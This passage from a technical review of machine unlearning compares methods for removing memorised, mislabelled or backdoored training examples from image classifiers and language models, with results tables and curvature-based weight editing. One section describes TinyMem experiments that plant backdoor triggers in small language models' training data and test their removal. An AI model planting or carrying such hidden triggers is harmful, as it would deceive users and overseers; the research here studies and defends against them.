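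The results on other data were similar, but the effect on accuracy for new images varied. On the house numbers, with a forget set from two classes, DEL was within 0.8 points of the retrained model on both measures, while fine-tuning left accuracy on the forget set 11 points too high. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's categories, DEL again came within 0.8 points on the forget set but lost 5.2 points on new images. Fine-tuning lost only 0.5 points on new images but left accuracy on the forget set 7 points too high.

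Torkzadehmahani and colleagues tested whether DEL's choice of channels matters by replacing them with random ones, keeping the same number in each layer. With a budget of 16%, the gap on the forget set grew from 2.9 to 8.6 points, so the choice does matter. But choosing individual weights by gradient left a similar gap of 8.3 points, so much of DEL's advantage over that rule may come from working with whole channels and from how it spreads them across the layers.

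In another test, they computed the scores from the whole training set instead of the forget set. With the two-class forget set and a budget of 15%, the gap grew only from 1.6 to 2.5 points, although a membership inference attack showed a clearer difference. With a forget set drawn at random from all classes, the two versions performed almost equally well. So although DEL is a good removal method, its success is weak evidence that it has found where a network stores particular examples.

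### How much there is to remove

Whether removal is easy or hard depends on what the network would do without the examples. Zhao and colleagues tested this with forget sets of 3,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One set had the lowest memorisation scores, one had scores closest to 0.5, and one had the highest. They judged each method by a "tug-of-war" score:

$$\text{ToW} = (1 - d_{\text{forget}})(1 - d_{\text{retain}})(1 - d_{\text{test}})$$

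Each $d$ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model, on the forget set, the retain set or new test images. A perfect match scores 1. Because the formula multiplies the three terms, a method that forgets well still scores low if it ruins the network's accuracy on other images.

For example, after SalUn removed the least memorised CIFAR-10 images, the network got 81.3% of them right, compared with 99.7% for the retrained model. Accuracy on the retain set was almost identical, and accuracy on new images was 5.1 percentage points lower. The score is therefore about 0.816 × 1.000 × 0.949 = 0.774.

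The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to match the original on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set.

| Method | Low memorisation | Medium memorisation | High memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 |
| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |
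| Relabelling all weights | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 |

For the least memorised images, leaving the original network unchanged works as well as the best method. The retrained model misclassifies only about nine of these 3,000 images, because thousands of similar images remain in the retain set. The original network classifies all of the most memorised images correctly, while the retrained model classifies only 23% of them correctly, so leaving the network unchanged works very badly for these images.

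Relabelling follows the opposite pattern to the other methods because it lowers accuracy whether or not accuracy should fall. After unlearning with SalUn, the network got about 560 of the 3,000 least memorised images wrong instead of nine. A membership inference attack classed 96% of these images as absent from the training data, compared with 1% for the retrained model. Over-forgetting therefore makes the removed examples stand out, which is bad for privacy. Relabelling's tendency to lower accuracy helps on heavily memorised images, where accuracy should fall a long way.

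This pattern does not hold on CIFAR-100, where SalUn hardly over-forgot the least memorised images and scored 0.964. It scored only 0.538 on the most memorised images because it left accuracy on them at 34%, compared with under 3% for the retrained model, and also damaged the rest of the network. NegGrad+ was the best method on CIFAR-100 at all three levels of memorisation, with scores of 0.986, 0.917 and 0.889.

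Removal can also be hard because the forget set resembles the retain set. Zhao and colleagues measured this entanglement in the network's internal representations by dividing the spread within the two sets by the distance between their averages. Every method did worse when the sets were highly entangled, and on CIFAR-10 the score for relabelling applied to all the weights fell from 0.767 to 0.443. Teaching the network a wrong label for one image probably also changes its answer for similar images in the retain set. The experiment does not fully separate the effect of entanglement from that of memorisation, because the average memorisation score also rose, from 0.08 in the least entangled forget set to 0.39 in the most entangled one.

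The tug-of-war score compares only average accuracy, so two models can match while getting different images right. Zhao and colleagues also measured how often the unlearned and retrained models disagreed on individual examples. For the most memorised CIFAR-10 set, disagreement was 7.1% after fine-tuning and 8.0% after SalUn, compared with 7.3% for the original model before unlearning. By that measure, neither method brought the network much closer to the retrained model. Two retrained models would also disagree on some examples, and without knowing how many, it is hard to judge how bad 7% is.

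### A different method for each group

A real forget set is likely to mix common examples with rare ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose the Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm (RUM), which splits the forget set by memorisation score and removes one group at a time. RUM treats the examples in each group as part of the retain set until it begins removing that group.

One test of RUM used a forget set with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from each of three levels of memorisation. Fine-tuning was the best method when applied once to the whole set, with a tug-of-war score of 0.849. Applying it to one group after another raised the score to 0.937. The full version of RUM scored 0.965. It did nothing about the least memorised images, used fine-tuning for the middle group and used SalUn for the most memorised.

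Fine-tuning on three random groups in turn scored only 0.712, so the groups have to differ in memorisation, and working in stages does not explain the gain. Using a separate method for each group raised the score further, from 0.937 to 0.965, but that difference is within the uncertainty of three runs, so this benefit is less certain than the benefit of splitting. The combination of methods may not be the best available, since SCRUB scored higher than fine-tuning on the medium-memorisation set.

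On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was the best method for every group, and splitting the examples into groups raised its score from 0.861 to 0.921. Splitting by the C-proxy, which takes less compute, usually helps too. On CIFAR-10, it raised fine-tuning's score from 0.731 to 0.927 but lowered SalUn's from 0.859 to 0.737.

A bigger problem for practical use is that Zhao and colleagues tuned the settings at each stage so that accuracy matched the retrained model's. Someone trying to avoid retraining doesn't have that model, so they would have to guess the settings and would probably get worse scores than those reported.

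### Are quickly learned examples harder to remove?

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that easy examples need little or no removal. By contrast, *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning* (Pan, Ying and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that examples a network learns quickly can become deeply embedded in its weights and take disproportionate effort to remove.

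They measure the difficulty of removing an example by estimating how far its removal would move the best weights:

$$\text{UGS}(x, y) = \left\| H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(x, y) \right\|$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L$ is the example's gradient and $H$ is the matrix that describes the loss curvature in every direction. An example scores high if its gradient is large in a direction where the loss is flat, because little else constrains the weights in that direction.

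Pan and colleagues suggest that quickly learned examples create directions of sharp curvature early in training, which later make these examples hard to remove. Their own correlations on CIFAR-10 do not support this. An example's link to sharp curvature had a correlation of −0.42 with how easily the network learned it and +0.57 with the difficulty of removing it. So the examples tied to sharp curvature tended to be hard to learn and hard to remove, whereas the hypothesis needs them to be easy to learn. (The paper's formal definition of forgettability runs the other way, with high values for examples that are easy to remove. But the paper also reports that UGS rises with curvature, which fits reading the +0.57 as difficulty.)

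These two figures also do not prove the reverse claim, that slowly learned examples are harder to remove. They are mathematically compatible with any correlation between ease of learning and difficulty of removal from about −0.99 to +0.51. Pan and colleagues measured the relationship directly over 60 runs and found it weak and inconsistent. By this measure, learning speed is therefore a poor guide to removal difficulty, but the evidence does not show that quickly learned examples are generally harder to remove.

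This does not contradict Zhao and colleagues, who compared predictions rather than weights. Removing a common example might shift the weights noticeably but leave the predictions unchanged, because similar examples support the same answers.

Pan and colleagues also propose Dual-Aware Training, a remedy for anyone who still controls the training. It adds a penalty for large differences in UGS between examples, so that the weights do not depend on some examples far more than on others. A second penalty brings the patterns of learning and forgetting closer together. They report that on CIFAR-10, MNIST and a set of film reviews, the method halves the mismatch between the two patterns and reduces the computation needed for later removal, without loss of accuracy.

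### Memorised sequences in language models

To test removal in language models, researchers need to know exactly which sequences a model has memorised. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, built TinyMem for this purpose, a collection of small models trained either on number sequences or on Wikipedia text. They planted two kinds of unwanted content in the training data:

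- Noise changes a few items at random. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11. The test is whether the model, given the clean opening, continues with the altered version.
- A backdoor is a trigger that replaces everything after it. If 10 is the trigger, the model might have to answer with 2, 2, 2 whatever the sequence should be.

The models took longer to learn the noise than the backdoors, as the coherent gradients hypothesis predicts.

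Sakarvadia and colleagues compared 17 methods and introduced five of them, including BalancedSubnet. BalancedSubnet builds on a simpler method, Subnet, which gives every weight an on-off switch and learns which small group of weights the model needs to produce the memorised sequences. A switch has no gradient because a tiny change does not flip it, so training treats it as a sliding scale when calculating updates. Subnet then sets the selected weights to zero.

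Subnet often selects weights that the model also needs for other things. BalancedSubnet penalises choosing weights that matter for ordinary sequences, so the search favours weights that affect the memorised sequences and little else. Stoehr and colleagues' method for erasing paragraphs without changing others has the same aim, but it adjusts weights instead of switching them off.

The table shows results for removing backdoors from four-layer models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

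| Method | Backdoors left, numbers | Accuracy, numbers | Backdoors left, Wikipedia | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Seconds, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 99.5% | 97.0% | 100% | 63.2 | none |
| Fine-tuning on unaffected data | 5.2% | 97.0% | 0% | 57.6 | 3,649 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected copies only | 0% | 77.6% | 0% | 79.9 | 6 |
| Greedy search | 98.6% | 96.7% | 95.1% | 105.2 | 531 |
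| Hard Concrete | 0.2% | 96.9% | 100% | 63.0 | 2 |
| Subnet | 1.1% | 61.6% | 96.8% | 109.8 | 0.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0% | 96.8% | 0% | 71.9 | 918 |

Of the methods that don't use fine-tuning, only BalancedSubnet removed the backdoors from the Wikipedia model, though perplexity rose by about 14%. Fine-tuning on unaffected data gave a better model but took four times as long. Hard Concrete, which was best at finding planted sentences in Chang and colleagues' tests, worked on the number sequences but had no effect on the Wikipedia backdoors.

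Noise was easier to remove. In the Wikipedia model, nearly every method that switched off neurons or weights eliminated it. Switching off neurons one at a time to find the important ones did about as well as BalancedSubnet in under a third of the time. BalancedSubnet's advantage is largest for content that follows a rule, which memorisation scores are also worst at finding.

In larger Pythia models, Sakarvadia and colleagues found that methods that select individual weights reduced memorisation more than those that select neurons. In image classifiers, however, DEL worked better when it selected whole channels than when it selected individual weights. DEL scores every weight separately in a single pass, so grouping weights may smooth out errors in the scores. A method that learns which weights to switch off accounts for how the weights work together, so it may not need this smoothing.

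Facts are a different case because a model may have learned them from many passages. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues discuss an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which choosing which parts of the model to change by their effect on its output did not help remove facts, and sometimes made removal worse. Choosing the parts by analysing how the model looks up facts worked better than changing the whole model.

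### Choosing a method

A sensible first step is to sort the forget set by memorisation, for instance with the C-proxy. If almost all the examples have low memorisation scores, the network's predictions may already be close to those of the retrained model, and aggressive removal could make them worse. But duplicates and errors that follow a pattern also have low scores, and together they can still have a large effect. Leaving the network unchanged may also fail to meet a legal duty to delete someone's data, whatever the scores.

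For a small classifier and a single removal request, retraining without the examples is simple and leaves no doubt that their influence is gone. For a large network with frequent requests, it may be worth retraining once without a typical forget set and using that model to tune a faster method for later requests. None of these experiments tests how well the tuned settings work on a different forget set.

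If the purpose of removing wrong labels is to improve accuracy, a method that lowers accuracy on new images by 5 points defeats that purpose, so fine-tuning is a safer start than DEL. Anyone who knows the right labels should use them. In the TinyMem tests on number sequences, fine-tuning on corrected copies together with the unaffected data removed all the noise and backdoors without reducing accuracy, but using the corrected copies alone damaged the model. For private photographs, matching the retrained model closely matters more, and DEL has the better record. Relabelling is risky for privacy because the examples it over-forgets can stand out.

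All of the methods recommended here for image classifiers need the retain set, either to fine-tune on or to repair the damage after a reset. BalancedSubnet needs only the memorised sequences and some ordinary ones for comparison, so it is practical for a language model whose full training data is unavailable. Fine-tuning may still give a better model if there is plenty of clean text and computing time.

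## Removing memorised content without a list of examples

A developer may want to stop a language model from reciting its training text but not know which passages it can recite. The full list could be very long. According to *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an article by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, the model Llama 3.1 70B can produce almost all of the first Harry Potter book when prompted with the opening words of chapter one.

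In 2025, Merullo and colleagues developed a method that removes memorised content in bulk by deleting the parts of a model's weights that matter least to its loss over a large sample of text. The user does not have to list the passages to remove, but also cannot choose which ones are removed.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Merullo and colleagues delete the weight directions in which the loss curves least. At first sight these seem the wrong ones to delete, because one would expect to find memorised content in the most sharply curved directions. When Garg and colleagues slightly changed the pixels of training images, the loss curved most sharply around memorised images, and Merullo and colleagues expect the same when the weights change. If a model gets an example right only because a few weights have exactly the right values, a small change to those weights sharply raises the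 loss on that example. Sule and colleagues found a similar link in image generators. When they left the ten most memorised images out of a training set of 1,024, the average curvature around the training images was lower throughout training.

This happens because they average the curvature over many examples. Suppose that, in a sample of a million passages, moving the weights in one direction affects only one memorised passage, with a curvature of 1,000. Moving them in another direction affects every passage, with a curvature of 0.5. For the memorised passage, the first direction is 2,000 times as sharp as the second. Averaged over the whole sample, however, the first direction's curvature is only 0.001, so the direction used for memorising looks 500 times flatter than the shared one.

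Merullo and colleagues write that such individual directions largely cancel out in the average. It would be more accurate to call this dilution, because their measure of curvature averages squared gradients, which are never negative:

$$\text{curvature along } v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(v \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat{y}_n \mid x_n)\right)^2$$

Here $v$ is a direction in which the weights $\theta$ can move, and $\hat{y}_n$ is an answer drawn at random from the model's own predictions for the input $x_n$. Because the model supplies the answers, the data needs no labels. This quantity is called the Fisher information. In the toy case with 100 examples, it corresponds to the mean squared pull, which was 100 times as large for the shared weight as for each private weight.

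These directions may be even flatter because the model predicts a fully memorised passage with near certainty, and confident predictions produce small gradients. Stoehr and colleagues found such small gradients for recited paragraphs.

### Estimating the curvature of a large model

A full description of the curvature needs one number for every pair of weights. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights, so its curvature matrix would have about 1.9 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues instead estimate the curvature with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a method from 2015.

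K-FAC relies on the way a layer's gradients are built. A layer multiplies its inputs $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get its outputs. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs, then the gradient for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is simply $g_i a_j$. The curvature matrix contains the average product of the gradients for every pair of weights, and K-FAC splits that average in two:

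$$\mathbb{E}[g_i a_j \, g_k a_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l]$$

The first factor comes from a matrix $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$, which records how the output gradients vary together. The second comes from $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$, which does the same for the inputs, also called activations. In matrix form,

$$F_W \approx G \otimes A$$

where $F_W$ is the curvature matrix for $W$, and the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of $G$ by every entry of $A$. For the layer with 44 million weights, $G$ and $A$ together have only about 137 million entries.

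K-FAC's split would be exact if the inputs and gradients were statistically independent. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that in practice they are not, and that K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps the same directions but remeasures the curvature along each one, which takes one more pass over the data, according to *Under the Influence* (2026).

### From curvature to deletion

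The next step is to break $W$ into pieces whose curvature is easy to calculate. The eigenvectors of $A$ are patterns of inputs that vary independently of each other in the sample, and each pattern's eigenvalue $\mu_j$ is its average squared strength. The eigenvectors of $G$ are patterns of outputs, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ that measure how sensitive the loss is to each. Pairing an output pattern $u_i$ with an input pattern $v_j$ gives one piece of the weight matrix, which detects $v_j$ and responds with $u_i$. Its estimated curvature is $\lambda_i \mu_j$, which is large only if the input pattern is common or strong and the loss is sensitive to the output pattern.

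The whole edit has five steps:

1. Run the model on a sample of text, record the inputs and output gradients of the chosen layers, and form $A$ and $G$. Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens.
2. Find the eigenvectors $U_A$ and $U_G$ and their eigenvalues.
3. Rewrite the weights in terms of these patterns, as $C = U_G^\top W U_A$. Each entry $C_{ij}$ is the strength of one pair.
4. Rank the pairs by $\lambda_i \mu_j$, and keep them from the top down until their curvature adds up to a chosen share of the total.
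5. Set the other entries of $C$ to zero and convert back, which gives the new weights $W' = U_G (C \odot M) U_A^\top$. Here $M$ is 1 for the pairs to keep and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry.

An invented layer with two inputs and two outputs shows the arithmetic. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad G = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

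Both $A$ and $G$ have the eigenvectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$ to give it length 1. The eigenvalues of $A$ are 9 and 1, respectively, so inputs whose two numbers are equal are much more common in the sample than inputs whose numbers are opposite. The eigenvalues of $G$ are 4 and 1.

| Input pattern | Output pattern | Curvature | Strength in $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 9 × 4 = 36 | 5 |
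| Equal | Opposite | 9 × 1 = 9 | −1 |
| Opposite | Equal | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 |
| Opposite | Opposite | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 |

The curvatures add up to 50. To keep 90% of the total, the edit retains the top two pairs (36 + 9 = 45) and deletes the other two. The new matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit leaves the layer's output for the common input $(1, 1)$ at $(4, 6)$, but changes its output for the rare input $(1, -1)$ from $(4, -2)$ to $(0, 0)$. It deleted a pair of strength 3 and kept one of strength −1 because it ranks pairs by curvature, not by their strength in the weights.

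Keeping only 60% of the curvature would leave just the first pair. The common input would then produce $(5, 5)$ instead of $(4, 6)$, so a harsher edit starts to damage ordinary behaviour too. The calculation is the same whether the rare input is the opening of a memorised web page or a sum that the model seldom has to do.

### Recitation in a language model

Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They first checked that memorised text relies more on the flat directions. At the input to the feed-forward part of layer 22, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23.1% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly.

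They edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model, keeping 60% of the curvature. They then tested the model on two kinds of memorised text. For passages from the training data, it had to produce 48 tokens after a 64-token opening. For 512 historical quotations, it had to produce the last eight tokens.

For comparison, they trained BalancedSubnet on a separate set of training passages. This method learns to switch off weights that produce known memorised sequences. They also tried deleting directions according to the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each direction. Ranking the directions this way needs no data. In the table, a continuation is near-exact if it was at least 75% the same as the original.

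| Edit | Training text, exact | Training text, near-exact | Quotations, exact | Quotations, near-exact | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 11.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 8.8% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 22.84 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 6.8% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 22.49 |

The curvature edit nearly eliminated exact recitation of training passages. It also removed most of the quotations, even though no quotations were used to choose its settings. However, it raised perplexity by 20%, a substantial loss of quality on ordinary text.

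BalancedSubnet left 60% of the quotations intact, but its forget set contained no quotations. This is a failure only if the aim is to remove memorised text in general. Someone who wanted to remove one publisher's books would want the model to keep other memorised text.

The singular-value results fit the theory less well, because a method that ignores the loss did about as well as the curvature edit on this model, with slightly lower perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two rankings may happen to agree because the weights may act most strongly on the most common input patterns, but they did not test this directly. They also noticed a couple of odd or incoherent continuations after the singular-value edit. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in a smaller model with 1 billion weights, where it left 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for singular values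 and 57.0% for BalancedSubnet.

The exact-match figures overstate how much memorised content was removed. In one sample, the original model continued a list of numbers with 018, 028, 038, and the edited model continued it with 019, 029, 039. This counts as a failure to recite, although the edited model had kept most of the pattern. It also still completed the preamble to the US Constitution correctly. For the opening of Harry Potter, it placed Privet Drive in London but then continued with the original sentence.

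On the training passages, BalancedSubnet's continuations differed more from the original text, on average, than the curvature edit's did, but often because they were nonsense. Given many memorised openings and some ordinary ones, the model just repeated the word "measure".

### Wrong labels in a vision model

Images allow a stricter test, because a mislabelled image has a correct label that the model should predict after editing. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet after giving 10% of the images random labels. They then edited the feed-forward matrices in its first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

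| Edit | Mislabelled images given their wrong label | Mislabelled images given their true label | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Singular values | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

This result is much better than the one for language. The edit removed nearly all of the wrong labels and improved the model instead of damaging it. A model that had never trained on the mislabelled images would presumably classify them about as well as it classifies new ones. By that standard, the edited model's 66.5% is close to what retraining would achieve, since it scored 71.7% on new images. The edit did not undo all the harm, however, as the same kind of model trained without wrong labels reached 77.2%.

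Curvature also worked better than singular values here, mainly in restoring true labels. The method's success depends on how the network was trained. With stronger weight decay, the penalty that keeps weights small, the sharp and flat directions differed more in how they responded to memorised and ordinary images.

### What else the language model lost

Random wrong labels have no value, so deleting them could only help the vision model. The flat directions of a language model, however, contain more than memorised text. Merullo and colleagues measured how much of its original performance the edited OLMo-2 7B kept on a range of tasks. It kept 95–106% on logical reasoning and 93–99% on open-book questions, where the prompt contains the source. The share fell to 74–86% on closed-book questions, where the model has to remember the fact, and 66–74% on mathematics. It was lowest for exact recitation,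 at 3–16%.

The scores on individual tasks show how the curvature edit compares with BalancedSubnet:

| Task | Original | Curvature edit | Share kept | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% | 75.6% |
| TriviaQA with the source page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% | 76.6% |
| PopQA, factual questions from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% | 77.9% |
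| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% | 27.2% |

The multi-step arithmetic score is well below the range given for mathematics as a whole, so the overall figures understate the worst damage. The object-counting score also fell, from 62.4% to 39.6%.

The edited model could reason correctly and still make an arithmetic error in the same answer. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly worked out 80 and 160 and wrote down 20 + 80 + 160, as the original model had done, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On exam-style questions, its mathematics score dropped from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

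Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation, such as a country and its largest city, and found that accuracy fell most on the rarest. It changed by only a few points for the most common relations, but fell by 78% for the relation between a company and its chief executive, one of the rarest. The ranking by frequency is approximate because it uses measurements from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.

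BalancedSubnet preserved facts and arithmetic much better than the curvature edit did. However, it lowered the score on a test of judging whether statements about sport are plausible from 84.0% to 66.4%, compared with 83.2% after the curvature edit. When there is a list of passages to remove, BalancedSubnet is probably the better choice if the model has to answer factual questions or do arithmetic. The curvature edit makes more sense when there is no list and the model will mostly work from documents in its prompt.

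### Why arithmetic and rare facts go with it

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate properly but with precise components that few other tasks use. Either would put arithmetic in directions that are flat on average, and their experiments do not distinguish between them.

A task's dependence on flat directions roughly predicts how much the edit reduces performance on it. In the edited layers, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions about 1.6 times as strongly as questions from an open-book science test did, and performance on that test hardly changed. Simple sums activated the flat directions more than ordinary text did, and performance on sums dropped.

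Flatness measures how little the sample of text depends on a direction. Memorised passages score low on this measure, but so does the name of a company's chief executive. The young cancer patient whose unusual case looks like a labelling error presents the same difficulty, except that here the user never sees the individual items and so cannot exclude any of them.

The choice of sample also affects what the edit removes. If the sample contained far more arithmetic, the directions used for sums would have higher average curvature, and the edit would be more likely to keep them. Testing this would take little compute, since collecting the statistics requires no training. Changing the sample would not protect every useful rare fact, though, unless the new sample included text that uses each one.

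### How much labelled text the method still needs

The curvature calculation needs no examples of memorised text, but Merullo and colleagues used some to decide which layers to edit and how much curvature to keep. They tried groups of up to three layers, with thresholds from 60% to 90%, and compared the results on about 500 passages they knew the model had memorised. The 3.4% figure comes from a separate set of about 500 passages.

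This is a weaker requirement than a forget set because, as the quotations show, the labelled passages don't have to be the ones that someone wants removed. But a developer who has no list of targets still has to find some text that the model reproduces from memory. Goodfire hopes that future versions could choose the layers using only statistics of the data.

Choosing layers this way also gives little evidence of where the model stores the text. In other experiments, the lower layers and attention mattered most for recitation, while this edit changed only feed-forward matrices in later layers. Blocking a late step in recitation could stop the output while leaving traces of the text in earlier layers. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some of them back. Recitation also partly recovered when they altered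 the prompts.

Estimates of the lowest curvatures can also be numerically unstable, although Merullo and colleagues do not think this affects the edit. K-FAC's assumptions leave some doubt about whether the directions it identifies as flat are actually flat.

### Repeating the test with exact curvature

Bernstein and colleagues calculated the Fisher information of each layer exactly for small networks. In one experiment, they added 500 images of random noise to CIFAR-10, gave each an arbitrary label, and trained a 20-layer image classifier until it classified every training image correctly. They then kept only the sharpest directions in one layer at a time. With about 45 directions left in the first layer, the network classified real photographs with close to its best accuracy at any setting, but gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their assigned labels.

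The same edit to the last layer did not work. Accuracy on photographs and accuracy on noise rose together as the edit kept more directions, and no setting removed one without the other. This result supports the general idea and explains why a search over layers was necessary in the language model.

The results also depended on which data was used to calculate the curvature. In a network trained with 10% wrong labels, Bernstein and colleagues compared curvature calculated on only the correctly labelled images with curvature calculated on the full training set. In a late layer, using the correctly labelled images separated right labels from wrong ones well, and using the full set separated them less clearly. When they edited all the layers together, only the correctly labelled images still separated them.

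This looks like a serious problem for anyone without a list, since picking out clean examples requires knowing which ones are wrong. Images that the network never trained on might solve it, because the network cannot have memorised them. Merullo and colleagues still got good results using images from the ImageNet training set, so the problem may be less severe in some networks.

Bernstein and colleagues calculated how much each image contributes to the curvature in each direction of the first layer. As expected, real photographs contributed most to the sharp directions and noise images to the flat ones. But photographs with wrong labels contributed in the same proportion all the way from sharp to flat, so sorting that layer's directions by curvature does not separate mislabelled photographs from correctly labelled ones. The network presumably processes a mislabelled photograph of a dog with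 the same general features as other dogs, because it still looks like a dog.

They also tried removing one example at a time, which reverses the choice of directions. For a single image, the directions to delete are the sharpest ones, because the model's answer for that image depends on them. After this edit, the model gave mislabelled images their true label more often than the wrong one it had memorised, and accuracy on other photographs fell by only about one percentage point. Noise images were less independent of each other, and deleting nine directions for one of them lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%. This version requires knowing which example to target, so it is closer to the methods that start from a forget set.

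Flat directions can hide an ability that the model has already learned. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small transformer to infer the rule connecting pairs of numbers in its prompt and apply it to a new number. The model first learned to do this for any rule, then got worse at new rules as it memorised the few in its training data. Keeping only the sharpest directions in one feed-forward layer recovered about half of the performance it had lost on new rules. Doing the same to the attention layer beside it made the model worse.

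### When deleting flat directions helps

Bernstein and colleagues use a simple linear model to work out when such an edit should improve predictions. Each example has $r$ useful features, which really do predict the label, and $d$ random ones, which they call a barcode. The barcode says nothing about the true label, but with a limited number of examples, $n$, the model can use it to fit labelling errors. Deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

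$$\Delta R = \text{noise} \times \frac{d}{n - r - d - 1}$$

where the noise is the variance that wrong labels add. With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and 100 barcode features, the fraction is 100/889, so the edit removes error equal to about 11% of the noise. With 10,000 examples it would be only about 1%, because there is less chance for the barcode to match the errors by accident.

That calculation assumes that one can tell the two kinds of feature apart. In a real network, all one has is the measured curvature, and a useful feature that varies too little gets mixed up with the barcode. In this model, where barcode features have a variance of 1, the threshold is

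$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n - r}}$$

or about 1.32 for the first example. A useful feature with a variance of 1.2 would be partly lost along with the noise.

Whether the edit is worthwhile depends on how many labels are wrong. If few are wrong, deleting any direction makes predictions worse on average, but if many are, the best number of directions to keep is somewhere between none and all. The vision transformer was trained with 10% random labels, so it is plausibly in the second group. A language model trained on mostly accurate text is more like the first, and company names and sums correspond to the weak but useful features.

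### Using flat directions to add facts

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, February 2026) uses the same calculation for the opposite purpose. It aims to teach a model new facts without damaging its other abilities. At each training step, it rotates the gradient into the K-FAC patterns and deletes the sharp components, so that the weights move only in the flat directions, which matter little to ordinary text.

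They used it to train 3,000 new facts into LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The model then correctly answered 80.5% of questions about those facts when the prompt was formatted as a question-and-answer task, and 57.4% when it wasn't. Its GSM8K score rose from 73.5% to 76.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts lowered it to 50.0%. As few as 100 samples of ordinary text were enough to protect the model's abilities. In a separate test on an image classifier small enough to calculate the exact curvature, K-FAC preserved old abilities nearly as well as the exact calculation did.

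The mathematics scores seem to conflict with those of Merullo and colleagues, who damaged GSM8K performance by editing flat directions. The two studies differ in their models, the matrices they edited and the size of their changes. Size matters because curvature describes the effect of small changes to the weights. CrispEdit makes many small changes, while the removal method deletes the weights' entire component in a direction, however large. In the two-input example, removing the flattest pair would be a large change, because its strength was 3, more than any other pair except the sharpest. Bernstein and colleagues raise the same issue about their own edits, which make large changes based on a measurement that is only reliable for small ones.

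Goodfire proposes repairing the damage by training wanted abilities back in after the edit. CrispEdit suggests a way to do this, because it shows that a model can learn thousands of facts through flat directions in a few minutes of computing time. A developer could use this to restore the names of chief executives, if someone can list them. However, any further training may also bring back the passages that the edit was meant to remove.

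## Steering memorised or corrupted examples into neurons that can be switched off

Most of the methods so far start with a finished network and try to find the weights that hold the unwanted content. A developer who controls training can avoid that search by deciding in advance where memorised content should go. In their 2023 paper on where networks store memorised examples, Maini and colleagues reserved part of every layer for content specific to individual examples, then switched that part off after training.

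### Example-tied dropout

Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Example-tied dropout makes the selection depend on the example:

1. In every layer, a fixed share of the neurons is on for every example. These are the shared neurons.
2. Each training example also has its own random selection of the remaining neurons, which are on when the network trains on that example. These are its private neurons, and the selection never changes.
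3. After training, the developer switches off all the private neurons and uses only the shared ones.

Different examples share some "private" neurons because a layer has far fewer neurons than the dataset has examples, but each private neuron is off for most examples.

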